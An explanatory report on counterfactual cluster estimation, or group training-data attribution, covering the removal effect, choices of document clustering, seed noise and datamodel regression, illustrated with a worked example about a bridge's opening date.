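# Counterfactual cluster estimation: tracing a language model's output to the groups of training data behind it

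## What it means to ask which training data produced an output

Counterfactual cluster estimation is a way to estimate how much a group of training documents contributed to a language model's output. That contribution is how much the model's behaviour would differ if its developers had trained it without the group. A group, or cluster, might be everything by one author, everything from one website, or every near-copy of a single text. Each cluster gets a number, which determines its rank.

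"Counterfactual cluster estimation" describes a task, not a particular algorithm, and nobody has an established claim to having coined the phrase. Researchers mostly write of group attribution, group influence or training data attribution, which is the general term for estimating how much given training data contributed to a given behaviour of a model. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft who wants AI companies to credit and pay the people behind their data, comes close to the idea in his interviews, under other names. In the Inner Cosmos podcast episode *Will AI kill our creativity or enhance it?* (2025), he imagined a chatbot that lists the "top twelve sources" along with each result, and he called the wider programme "data dignity". The summary of an earlier talk of his, UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), uses the term "provenance calculation mechanism", but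 neither term comes with a method.

### How a model takes in its training data

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable values called parameters, often many billions of them. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training starts with random parameters. A program has the model compute these probabilities at each position in a batch of text, then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually come next slightly more likely. It repeats this with more batches until the planned amount of training is done.

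The rest of this report uses three quantities from this procedure. The first is the log-probability of a response. Suppose a response has three tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5, the second 0.2 given the first, and the third 0.1 given the first two. The probability of the whole response is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. For a response of several hundred tokens, this product becomes too small to work with easily, so researchers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. In this example, the natural logarithm is −0.7 − 1.6 − 2.3 = −4.6. The log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the response.

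The loss is the same quantity with its sign flipped, usually averaged over tokens. Training tries to make it small. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter moves a little. With the gradient in hand, the program takes a small step downhill:

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, ∇L for the gradient of the loss on the current batch, and η for the size of the step. (Practical training programs use refinements of this rule, but the principle is the same.)

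The update rule doesn't store individual documents. A document enters as part of a batch, helps determine one step, and drops out of the computation. The next batch then changes the same parameters again. A document's contribution also depends on when it arrives, because the gradient at step 10,000 depends on parameters that the previous 9,999 steps produced. Lanier complained on Inner Cosmos that in training "we don't keep track of which source documents were involved". This is a fair point about record-keeping, and developers could keep such a log. But the log would only show whether a document was in the training set, not how much it contributed to a particular sentence the finished model produced.

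A model's parameters aren't laid out to show who contributed what, and Lanier contrasts this with the Talmud. In Beauty at Work's *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a January 2026 podcast conversation, he pointed out that each generation of commentators has its own place on the Talmud's page, so a reader can see whose words are whose.

Single documents may also be the wrong place to look. *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a research summary from the AI company Anthropic, describes estimates of influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters. A small fraction of the training sequences made up most of the estimated influence on a typical response, but the influence of any one sequence was much smaller than the information content of a typical sentence. These figures come from an approximation rather than from retraining, so they are only tentative evidence. If they are roughly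 right, a search for the one document behind an answer will usually find none with much influence, and a group of documents is a more promising unit.

### From deleting an observation to deleting a cluster

Statisticians had a version of this question long before there were language models. Someone fits a line to a set of observations and wants to know whether the result hangs on one of them. The natural test is to delete that observation, fit the line again and see how far it moves. In 1977 the statistician R. Dennis Cook turned the test into a measure, in an article in the journal *Technometrics*:

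D_i = Σ_j (ŷ_j − ŷ_j(i))² / (p · s²)

Here ŷ_j is the fitted model's prediction for observation j, and ŷ_j(i) is the prediction for j after refitting the model without observation i. The sum runs over all observations, p is the number of coefficients, and s² is the estimated variance of the errors. A large D_i means that deleting observation i changes the predictions a lot.

For linear regression, an exact formula gives the new fit from quantities already present in the old one, without refitting. Neural networks have no such formula. The direct way to learn what a language model would be like without a cluster is to train another model on the remaining data, and Anthropic called doing this repeatedly "prohibitively expensive". Most of the technical work on the subject is an attempt to get the answer with less computation.

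The question itself has shifted too. Cook's measure takes one observation and looks at all the predictions. Cluster estimation takes a whole group of documents and looks, as a rule, at one response. It has four steps:

1. Divide the training data into clusters.
2. Fix a response score, the number whose change will count as a change in behaviour. Usually this is the log-probability that the model gives to a fixed response after a fixed prompt.
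3. Estimate for each cluster how much the score would fall if the cluster had not been in the training data.
4. Rank the clusters by the size of that fall.

Step 1 can group the training data by source, author, topic or several other principles. The methods differ in step 3, but all of them need a defined quantity to estimate.

### The removal effect

That target is the removal effect. Let S be the full training set, C a cluster within it, and v(S) the response score of a model trained on S. Then

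removal effect of C = E[v(S)] − E[v(S without C)]

where E stands for the average over random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the initial parameters and the order of the batches. A positive removal effect means that the cluster made the response likelier. If v is a log-probability, the effect also has a direct reading as a ratio. An effect of 2 means that the response is about e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable with the cluster as without it, and an effect of 6 means about 400 times.

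*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) applies a closely related definition to diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step. It estimates how much each class of object or artistic style in the training data contributed to a given picture. *GUDA* splits the data into groups that share no items and defines a group's influence as the full model's score for the picture minus the score of a model retrained without that group. Ideally the score would be the picture's log-probability, but calculating that repeatedly for a diffusion model takes too much computation, so *GUDA* uses a lower bound that is easier to compute.

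A strongly negative score can mean that a group influenced the model by making the output less likely. They write that a positive score indicates that the group contributed to the picture, while a negative or near-zero score suggests that it had little influence. That is right for a near-zero score, at least for that one removal, but not for a strongly negative one. Suppose a cluster of articles debunks a popular myth and a response repeats the myth. Training on the articles may well make the response less likely, and the removal effect would then be negative and possibly large.

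### Four clusters

A small invented case makes the definition concrete, and it will serve for later comparisons as well. Suppose a model answers a question about the opening date of a town's bridge, in the style of a newspaper notice. The training data contain four clusters of interest. Cluster A is an archive of such notices, which taught the model the style. Clusters B and C are two reference works, each of which gives the date. Cluster D is a cookery forum. The response score, measured above the score of a model trained without any of the four, follows a simple rule:

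- add 2 if A is in the training data;
- add 6 if B or C or both are in the training data;
- add nothing for D.

These values are already averages over seeds. With all four clusters present the score is 8.

| Removed from the training data | Score | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8 | – |
| A | 6 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 0 |
| B and C together | 2 | 6 |
| A, B and C together | 0 | 8 |

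Ranking the single clusters by removal effect puts A first, with B, C and D tied for last. B and C rank this low because the model still learns the date from one when the other is removed. Each effect correctly measures what would have happened without that one cluster, but someone who reads the ranking as a list of who supplied what will wrongly conclude that the reference works mattered no more than the cookery forum. The four single effects add up to 2, while the clusters jointly account for 8.

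This can happen even if B and C share no documents, as long as they teach the same thing, which is called redundancy. Lanier described the same problem on Inner Cosmos when asked about material that huge numbers of people have posted. He said that a million people might be interchangeable in the first slot of the list, and that one would need a measure of fungibility as well as a measure of influence. The removal effect alone does not measure fungibility. Removing B and C together reveals the 6, but someone has to think of removing that pair, and the number of possible combinations grows fast. Four clusters allow 16 different training sets, and twenty allow more than a million.

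### What it means to take data out

The words "S without C" in the formula don't fully specify a training run. Suppose a cluster makes up a tenth of the training text and the full run takes 100,000 steps. What should the run without the cluster look like?

One option is to stop after 90,000 steps, when the remaining text is used up. The new model has then trained without the cluster, but it has also trained for fewer steps, and its score may fall for that reason alone. If the cluster is large, the result can be badly misleading. For example, if the cookery forum D were 30 per cent of the data, cutting the run by 30 per cent might lower the score of the bridge response quite a bit, and D would have a positive removal effect even though the model learned nothing relevant from it.

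Another option is to keep all 100,000 steps and show the remaining documents more often, about 1.1 times each instead of once. This keeps training length from affecting the comparison, but it gives every other cluster slightly more weight. Murata and colleagues did something like this for their larger models, which they retrained with "the same recipe and budget".

A developer could also fill the gap with fresh text. This is perhaps the most realistic option, since a company that lost access to a source would be unlikely to leave the gap empty. The measured effect is then always relative to the replacement text. The model still gives the bridge date if a third reference work replaces reference work B, but not if song lyrics replace both B and C.

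These answer different questions, so none of them is the single correct one, and an estimate is hard to interpret unless the choice is stated. The zero for D in the table depends on the assumption that the amount of training stays the same.

The result also depends on where the new run starts. Training a large model from random parameters takes so much computation that researchers often start from an already trained model and repeat only the fine-tuning, a shorter second stage of training on a smaller dataset. Murata and colleagues did this in their large-scale settings. The comparison then measures only the effect of the fine-tuning data. If the starting model had already learned an artistic style, both models in the comparison have it, and the group of training data with that style will look less important than it was to the system as a whole.

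An experiment in *TRAK* (2023), a paper on attribution for large models, avoided this difficulty by testing a small pre-trained language model on 50 facts for which its accuracy was 0 per cent before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the full set of documents, its accuracy was 100 per cent. Whatever the model knew about these facts must therefore have come from the fine-tuning data, so removing documents from that data tested their effect without interference from pre-training.

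Finally, some researchers study the effect of adding data instead of removing it. Anthropic asked how the parameters, and therefore the output, would change if the training set contained another copy of an example. For a tiny change in the weight of one document, adding and removing have nearly equal and opposite effects. For whole clusters, the effects can differ completely. In the bridge example, the score depends only on whether A is present, so adding a second copy of A doesn't change the score, whereas removing A lowers it by 2.

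### Why one retrained model is not enough

Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds produce different models, which give the same response somewhat different probabilities. So the difference in probability between one model trained with a cluster and one trained without it reflects both the cluster's effect and random variation between runs.

This problem is worse when the effect is small relative to the random variation between runs. In an invented example, the response score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1, and a cluster's true removal effect is 0.5. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the variation follows a bell curve, the difference will have the wrong sign about 36 per cent of the time, and an auditor would report that the cluster made the response less likely when the cluster actually made it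 more likely. Reducing the standard error of the estimated effect to 0.25 would take 32 runs with the cluster and 32 without.

Repeating each training run with different seeds multiplies an already large amount of compute. Murata and colleagues count N + 1 training runs for N groups, one with the full data and one with each group left out. Ten groups therefore need 11 runs, or 352 with 32 seeds for each training set. Researchers who retrain tend to use fewer runs and smaller models. The *TRAK* experiment fine-tuned several models on each reduced training set and averaged their accuracy.

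A response's probability can be averaged across seeds either directly or as a log-probability. If the response has probability 0.1 under one seed and 0.001 under another, the average probability is about 0.05, while the average log-probability corresponds to a probability of 0.01. Averaging log-probabilities gives more weight to seeds under which the response is very unlikely, so the two methods can rank clusters differently.

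The removal effect measures how much more likely a cluster makes a response, averaged across the models that the training procedure might have produced. An auditor, however, typically has one deployed model and wants to know where one of its responses came from. If that model gives the response a high probability through a fluke of its random seed, the removal effect will rightly attribute the fluke to no cluster.

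One could instead compare the deployed model itself with models retrained without the cluster, but this biases the estimated contribution upward. The deployed model produced the response, so it is likely to assign that response a higher probability than a retrained model would. Suppose that cluster D has no effect, and that the deployed model P and a retrained model Q differ only in their seed. If we sample many responses from P and subtract each one's log-probability under Q from its log-probability under P, the average difference approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models agree exactly. A cluster with no effect will therefore still appear, on average, to have made the responses more likely. The bias is similar for all clusters, so it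 affects their ranking less than it affects estimates of how much each one contributed. Training the models on both sides of the comparison with fresh seeds removes it.

### Scoring a response is different from asking for a new one

The response score is computed on a fixed piece of text. After retraining, the program gives the new model the old prompt and response and records the probability the model assigns to that response, without generating any new text. This is precise and takes little compute. Unlike a comparison of two written answers, it yields a number that can change by small amounts.

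The removal effect measures the change in an output's log-probability, so it doesn't predict what the new model would have written. Suppose the original model gives one answer to a question with probability 0.51 and another with probability 0.49, and removing a cluster swaps the two probabilities. The removal effect for the first answer is only ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.04, but the model's preferred answer has changed. On a different question, removing a cluster might lower the probability of the preferred answer from 0.99 to 0.60. The removal effect is then ln(0.99/0.60) = 0.5, more than twelve times as large, but the preferred answer stays the same.

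The probability of a response also depends on its wording. A model retrained without the newspaper archive A might still give the right date for the bridge, but in a plain sentence. The original response, phrased as a notice, would then be less likely, and A would get credit for it. That credit is correct, since A did make *that text* more likely, but someone who cares only about the date needs a score that ignores phrasing, such as the log-probability of the date tokens alone or the share of attempts in which the model gets the date right. The accuracy score in the *TRAK* experiment also ignores phrasing.

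A new model's writing can also be worse in ways the fixed score doesn't measure, or differ in ways that matter more to an auditor than the loss of one sentence. Finding out what the system would have said instead requires generating new responses and comparing them, and sampling adds noise to that comparison.

### Removing a text and imagining a world without it

The removal effect is narrower than the word "counterfactual" suggests. If a novelist had never written her book, there would be no reviews, fan sites, parodies or encyclopaedia entry about it, but removing the book's text leaves all of these in the training data. Murata and colleagues use the word in an operational sense, to mean a comparison between models trained with and without a group, and do not claim to offer a full causal model of how the data came about.

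With this restriction, measuring the removal effect doesn't require deciding who was original. David Eagleman, who interviewed Lanier for Inner Cosmos, objected that a poet credited by a chatbot was himself shaped by an entire culture, so the credit should also go to everyone who influenced him. Lanier granted the difficulty but replied that people have to count as sources anyway, more or less as an article of faith. The removal effect doesn't need that assumption because it only describes what a training procedure does when certain files are missing. It does, however, depend heavily on how the files are grouped. Removing a novel may change the response very little if its reviews are in another cluster, but a lot if they are in the same cluster and are removed with it.

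## What counts as a cluster

The person doing the analysis decides whether a novel and its reviews go into the same cluster. That person usually chooses a partition, which divides the training set into groups so that every document belongs to exactly one group. Ten documents can be partitioned in 115,975 ways, and a web corpus has billions of documents.

### Why attribute to groups

A single document's effect is usually too small to tell from noise. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) argues that deleting one example out of billions is unlikely to change a model by a statistically significant amount. Suppose the response score has a standard deviation of 1 between seeds, and removing a document changes the expected score by 0.001. Shrinking the standard error to half that effect would take 8 million training runs with the document and 8 million without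 it. If a thousand such documents have a joint effect of 1, the same relative precision takes 8 runs with the group and 8 without it.

Grouping the data also reduces the number of effects to estimate. If a billion web pages are sorted into 24 topics, leaving out each topic in turn takes 25 training sets, including the full set. Leaving out each page in turn would take a billion and one.

People rarely ask about single documents. Murata and colleagues want attribution by group for assessing copyright, paying data providers and debugging. A newspaper negotiating a licence, for example, wants to know about its whole archive.

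### Grouping by source, label or near-duplication

Grouping by source or author needs only metadata, such as a web address or a byline, and the clusters match the people who could receive payment or withdraw their text. But web sources are extremely uneven in size. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) counted the site names in a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. About 18,500 sites had more than a thousand documents each, and 14.7 million had fewer. With so many small sites, testing the effect of removing each one is hardly easier than doing the same for individual documents.

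*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) includes a measure that retrains a small model without each source, but it also uses a shortcut that scores a source by averaging the estimated influence of up to five of its documents. This average doesn't grow with the size of a source, so a site with five pages and a site with five million can get the same score, even if removing the larger one would change the model far more.

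Topic labels give fewer and larger clusters. Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, a scheme with 24 topics and 24 formats, where a format is a kind of page such as a tutorial or an academic article. They had a large language model label sample pages and revised the definitions where its answers were uncertain. They then trained small classifiers to reproduce the labels, which made it practical to label the whole 200-billion-token corpus. The categories partly reflect what the labelling model could distinguish. For example, its answers were uncertain between comment sections and discussion forums, so WebOrganizer combines them into one format.

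Near-duplication groups texts that are almost copies of each other. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes one method, which links any two texts whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set of texts as a cluster. If text 1 resembles text 2 and text 2 resembles text 3, all three end up in the same cluster, even when texts 1 and 3 look different. A low threshold can therefore merge independent works, while a high one leaves light paraphrases in separate clusters.

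Merging near-copies is useful because it removes one kind of redundancy. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses a benchmark of invented facts, which a model can learn only from the documents that state them, and reports that redundancy lowers the performance of document-level attribution. Near-duplicate detection will still miss some redundancy, because two independently written reference works can give the same date but have almost no sentences in common.

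### Grouping by embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Wettig and colleagues used embeddings to build a rival to their own labels. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Embed. A model with 140 million parameters turns each document i into a vector e_i.
2. Run k-means. The algorithm starts with K centres, assigns each document to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats until little changes. This reduces Σ_i ‖e_i − c(i)‖², the total squared distance between each document and its centre c(i). Wettig and colleagues set K to 24.
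3. Label. K-means returns numbered clusters without names, so a person or a language model has to read some documents from each and describe what they share.
4. Inspect. The analyst checks what the clusters actually follow, which may not be what the names suggest.

Wettig and colleagues compared the clusters with their topic and format labels using normalised mutual information, which is 0 if two groupings are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The clusters scored about 0.46 against topic and only 0.13 against format. Going from 24 clusters to 576 changed these figures by at most 0.03.

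So embedding clusters are mostly topic clusters, at least with this embedding model. In the bridge example, the model learned its style from notices about weddings, roadworks and council meetings. K-means would probably put these notices in different clusters, and the estimate would then not attribute the style to any single cluster.

### Grouping by gradients

Comparing documents' gradients is one way to group them by what the model learns from them. A document's gradient gives the direction in which training on it would move the parameters, and two documents about unrelated subjects can move them in nearly the same direction.

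Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, applied this idea to 5,000 instruction–response pairs and a model with 4 billion parameters, of which fine-tuning adjusted a small added set of 2.2 million. The program first computes one gradient per document. It compresses each gradient to 6,800 numbers and rescales them, because otherwise the few directions to which the loss is most sensitive would dominate. Then it looks for 500 shared directions, called atoms, such that a few of them approximately reproduce each document's gradient:

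g_i ≈ Σ_j α_ij · d_j

Here g_i is the processed gradient of document i, d_j is atom j, and most of the weights α_ij are zero. The cluster for atom j consists of the documents with a non-zero weight on that atom. Since a document can have several non-zero weights, these clusters overlap.

Rosser measured each atom's coherence, the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of its top 20 documents. The five most coherent atoms corresponded to types of task: short factual questions, grammar editing, yes/no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories. Each type spans subjects such as science and history.

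Most of the atoms were much less coherent. Only 43 of the 500 scored above 0.1, and Rosser regards the majority as noise or overly broad mixtures. The result also depends on a setting that controls how few atoms are used to describe each document. At one value, the typical atom covered about 100 documents. At a tenth of that value it covered about 2,500, and at ten times that value it covered none.

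To test whether the atoms affected the model's behaviour, Rosser tried adding five of them to its parameters and subtracting them. Shifting the parameters one way along an atom for bulleted lists raised the share of answers with bullets from 33 to 94 per cent, and shifting them the other way cut it to zero. This is good evidence that the atom's direction controls the behaviour, but Rosser didn't retrain the model without the atom's documents, so the effect of removing them is unknown. The atom's coherence was only 0.103, so coherence is a poor guide to which clusters matter.

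The groupings would probably treat the bridge example as follows:

| Grouping | Two documents go together if | Entries on the bridge in B and C | Notices in archive A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | they come from the same site or author | apart | together |
| Topic label | a classifier gives them the same subject | together | scattered |
| Format label | a classifier gives them the same kind of page | together | together |
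| Embedding | their vectors lie near the same centre | together | mostly scattered |
| Near-duplication | their wording is almost the same | apart, unless one copied the other | apart |
| Gradient | they push the parameters the same way | together | together |

### What grouping gains and loses

Before Ley and colleagues' *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, researchers often scored a group by scoring every member and adding up the results, which saves no computation. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* adapted several existing methods so that the computation they need depends on the number of groups. It also allowed the score to be any function of the trained model, such as the log-probability of one output or accuracy on a test set.

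Ley and colleagues tested classifiers for tables, images and text, with groups of up to 1,024 examples. They compared random groups with groups formed by k-means on the raw data, on the model's internal representations and on gradients taken near the model's output. Grouping by gradients worked best. Scoring groups was up to 10 to 50 times faster than scoring examples one at a time, depending on the setting.

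In one test they deleted the 75 per cent of training examples with the lowest scores and retrained the model. Better scores should leave a more accurate model. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy was 87.5 per cent with group scores and 74.4 per cent with individual scores. Group scoring took 35 seconds and individual scoring took 492. On a text task with two possible answers, accuracy was 83.3 per cent with group scores and 46.4 per cent with individual scores. Since 46.4 per cent is worse than guessing, part of the advantage comes from how badly the individual scores did.

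Grouping made mislabelled examples harder to find. For one method on the same text task, detection fell from 0.667 with single examples to 0.605 with groups of 64 and 0.508 with groups of 256, where 0.5 is chance. That makes sense if wrong labels are scattered, because a mislabelled example then shares its score with many correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, however, another method did as well with groups of 256 as with single examples.

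All of these were small or medium-sized classifiers, and Ley and colleagues left training sets of a billion examples to future work. Later research has applied groups to larger generative models, but often to measure a different quantity. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) sorted examples into 26 subject areas and measured how well each example's contribution aligned with progress towards the final parameters. Science and computing made up a large share of the lowest contributors in the first half of training. Later, their share fell and books and literature became more common among the lowest contributors. A topic's score can therefore depend on which part of training is studied, and this score doesn't involve any model response.

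### The same data, divided differently

In the bridge example, reference works B and C each score 0 as separate clusters, but score 6 as a single cluster. Merging them therefore moves them from the bottom of the ranking to the top and archive A down to second place, even though the model, the data and the response are unchanged.

Splitting a cluster can have the opposite effect. Suppose either half of archive A would be enough to teach the style. If the analyst makes each half its own cluster, both score 0 and the archive drops out of the ranking. An AI company that didn't want to owe anyone anything could get this result without falsifying any numbers, by splitting the data into small enough clusters.

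Contributors can also manipulate the units to increase their pay. Burnat and Davidson simulated data providers who submitted copies and near-copies under false names and were paid by a rule for dividing credit. Cheating earned 1.74 times the honest payment when each name counted as a separate contributor, but 0.96 times when the system first merged similar submissions. Merging relies on the copies resembling each other, so it doesn't detect a provider who submits different documents under each false name. Detecting that takes evidence about who owns the accounts.

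The removal effect of a fixed cluster C doesn't depend on how the other documents are grouped, because "S without C" is the same set either way, though C's rank can still change. This stability is useful, and some other scores lack it. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) showed that under a common method of dividing credit, splitting the remaining data into smaller groups can lower the score of an unchanged group.

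### Documents that fit two clusters

A newspaper notice that gives the bridge's opening date belongs with archive A for its style and with the reference works for its content. K-means puts it in only one of these clusters, so it isn't counted in the other cluster's removal effect. Murata and colleagues leave overlapping groups to future work.

The removal effect doesn't require the clusters to form a partition. An analyst can put the notice in both clusters, remove each cluster separately, and get two well-defined effects. But the analyst can't treat these effects as shares of a total, because both removals include the notice.

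Another option is to make a separate cluster for each combination of properties. Crossing WebOrganizer's 24 topics with its 24 formats gives 576 clusters, each smaller and its effect harder to measure. Wettig and colleagues faced a similar problem when choosing how much of each combination to train on. They expected a direct search over all 576 to take a lot of compute and be sensitive to noise, so they chose the topic and format proportions separately and multiplied them.

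### Clusters whose effects cancel

The training data might also include a local history forum. Half of its posts give the right date for the bridge and raise the response score by 3, while the other half give a wrong date and lower it by 3. If the effects are additive, removing the whole forum doesn't change the score, so its measured effect is zero, like the cookery forum's. Removing only one half would reveal that half's effect by changing the score by 3.

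Ley and colleagues found that in their highest-scoring random groups of 64, roughly half of the members had positive individual scores and half had negative ones. In the highest-scoring gradient group of the same size, all were positive. Grouping by source does not prevent such mixtures. In *Predictive Data Selection*, Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that choosing training data by whole web domain suffers from noise within each domain.

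Sometimes even a single document is too coarse a unit. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Coalson and colleagues that traced toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model. Dropping the 10 per cent of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33 per cent but noticeably damaged the model's general language ability. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. Penalising about 2 per cent of tokens during training instead cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The finer unit clearly helped, although the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a penalty pushes the model away from a token while deletion only leaves it out.

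### Habits spread over the whole corpus

A model's punctuation or its even, explanatory tone may come from small contributions across almost all of its training data. Removing one site or topic leaves plenty of other text from which the model can learn the same style, so every cluster scores close to zero.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, offer some evidence that style behaves this way. They trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on literary texts, then had each generate sentences. For each sentence, they ranked the training passages by estimated influence, took a single training step on the top-ranked ones, and measured how much the sentence's probability changed. For the literary model, the average change was 98 per cent with the top passage and 471 per cent with the top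 20. Random passages gave about 43 per cent in both cases. For the Wikipedia model, the change fell from 134 per cent with the top passage to 77 per cent with the top 20, as would be expected if facts depend on one or two passages. The literary corpus had only 2 million tokens, so the difference between the models may not be the same at larger scale.

A widespread habit can score high only if researchers define the cluster by the habit itself. This can work for bulleted lists, but a cluster defined by comma use would include nearly all of the text. A model trained on the rest would differ in so many ways that researchers could learn little about commas from the comparison.

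### Whether any partition is the right one

Gradient clusters are arguably the most natural kind, since they group examples by how they change the model during training, and their members' effects are less likely to cancel out. But they have no names until someone names them, they can change as the model trains, and Rosser's method found few coherent ones. They also may not answer the question someone has. For example, a cluster of yes/no questions can't tell a publisher whether its archive mattered.

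Experiments on choosing training data also found no single best way to group it. Wettig and colleagues used each of their groupings to choose a training mixture for a model with 1 billion parameters. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 51.6 per cent to 53.2 with embedding clusters, 53.4 with formats, 53.7 with topics, and 54.6 with topics and formats combined. The best mixture also depended on the test, with much more science for exam-style questions and more pages on home and hobbies for a test of everyday common sense. These experiments changed the proportions of groups and didn't measure the effect of removing them, but choosing data is closely related to attribution, so attribution probably has no single best partition either.

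The question being asked has to determine the clusters. Matlin and colleagues recommend matching the unit of attribution to the unit of intervention, meaning whatever the developer could remove or change. For a licensing dispute, the cluster is the publisher's archive plus any copies on other sites that would disappear with it. For the source of the bridge date, it is every document that states the date, so B and C belong in one cluster. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that no single form of attribution can serve writers, readers, publishers and AI companies, because their goals conflict. They want these parties to negotiate what to attribute case by case. If money depends on the outcome, the parties should agree on the clusters before anyone sees the scores.

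Trying several partitions is worthwhile because a cluster's name may not explain its score. Matlin and colleagues warn that topic, source and a repeated phrase can be rival explanations for the same influence. If a cluster of local newspapers has a large effect on the bridge response, an analyst can regroup the same documents by subject and by format and estimate again. If notices on any subject have a large effect and articles about bridges in other formats have a small one, format is the more likely explanation.

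## Estimating effects by training many models

The most direct way to estimate removal effects is to leave out each cluster in turn and retrain, which takes K + 1 training sets for K clusters. This method doesn't approximate how the model learns, so it can be used to check methods that need less compute.

Leaving out one cluster at a time is also wasteful, because a run that leaves out only cluster 1 gives almost no information about the others. If the developer instead leaves out many randomly chosen clusters in each run, every run gives some information about every cluster, because each one is either included or left out.

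### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, built a general method on this idea. A datamodel is a simple function that predicts the response score from a list of which data were in the training set. Building one takes four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, all the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset.
3. Record each model's score on the output of interest.
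4. Fit a linear function to the results:

predicted score = w_0 + Σ_i w_i · x_i

Here x_i is 1 if item i was in the subset and 0 if it wasn't, and the weight w_i is how much item i adds to the prediction. The predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' weights.

Their main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images, so each datamodel needed 50,000 weights. They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the photographs. This was feasible only because training one classifier took 17 seconds on a single GPU. The score was the margin by which the classifier rated the correct label above the highest-rated wrong one. The fitting step also penalised large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Without this penalty, datamodels fitted to all 300,000 classifiers predicted worse than datamodels fitted to 10,000 with a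 well-chosen penalty.

On new random halves of the data, predicted and actual scores had a correlation above 0.99. Each actual score was an average over 100 classifiers trained on the same half, so the correlation measures how well a datamodel predicts the expected score rather than the result of one run.

Ilyas and colleagues then ran a harder test, closer to cluster removal. They removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen images from the full training set, retrained, and compared the change in score with the predicted change. The rank correlation was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a set of satellite images. These figures pool removals of very different sizes, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Still, the CIFAR-10 datamodels had been fitted only to random halves of the training set, so they might not have worked for small removals from the full set.

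The datamodels could also identify small groups of training images with large effects. For about a fifth of the test photographs, they predicted that removing fewer than 40 selected training images would make classifiers get the photograph wrong. Across the full sample of 300 photographs, retraining without the selected images had the predicted result more than 90 per cent of the time.

### What the method costs for clusters

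Nobody can train 300,000 large language models, but most of those runs were needed because there were 50,000 weights to estimate. With K clusters there are only K weights, so estimating them takes fewer runs.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the response score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer wants each estimate to have a standard error of 0.25. Leaving out one cluster at a time takes 32 runs for each training set. If the developer instead includes each cluster with probability 0.5 and fits a linear function, they need roughly 64 runs plus one per cluster, provided the clusters' effects add up.

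| Clusters | Runs, leaving out one at a time | Runs, random subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 352 | about 75 |
| 100 | 3,232 | about 165 |

Non-additive effects act as extra noise and raise the figures for random subsets. With either approach, the developer can reuse the trained models to score any number of responses without further training.

### The weights depend on the subsets

The two approaches estimate different quantities, as the bridge example shows. Reference works B and C both supply the opening date. Suppose the developer includes each of the four clusters independently with probability p. Adding B raises the score by 6 if C is missing, which happens with probability 1 − p, and by 0 if C is present. The fitted weight for B is the average increase, 6(1 − p), and C gets the same weight. The style archive A always adds 2, and the cookery forum D always adds 0.

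| | A | B | C | D | B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodel, p = 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Datamodel, p = 0.9 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| True removal effect | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The reference works rank above the archive at p = 0.5 and below it at p = 0.9, with the order changing at p = 2/3. The weights are correct at each p, in the sense that no other linear function fits the sampled subsets better. The weight for B approaches its removal effect of 0 as p approaches 1, and approaches 6 as p approaches 0, because B would add 6 to a model trained on none of the other clusters.

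A high p is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to know what would happen if one publisher withdrew its text. But few runs leave any given cluster out, so p = 0.9 takes about 2.8 times as many runs as p = 0.5 for the same precision. A high p also poorly predicts the effect of removing B and C together, giving 1.2 instead of 6. A low p reveals redundant clusters, but its estimates apply to models trained on much less data than the deployed one. Shapley values, which a later section covers, avoid picking a single p by averaging over all of them. Ilyas and colleagues saw the same kind of trade-off when they found that datamodels fitted to subsets of different sizes were good at predicting different kinds of removal.

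Fixing the subset size, as Ilyas and colleagues did, also affects the estimates. The effect is small with 50,000 images but large with four clusters. If every training set contains exactly two of the four, the average score is 4.7 for sets with D and 7.3 for sets without it. D looks harmful only because it takes a place that a useful cluster could have had. A linear fit to such data can recover the differences between the weights but not their absolute size.

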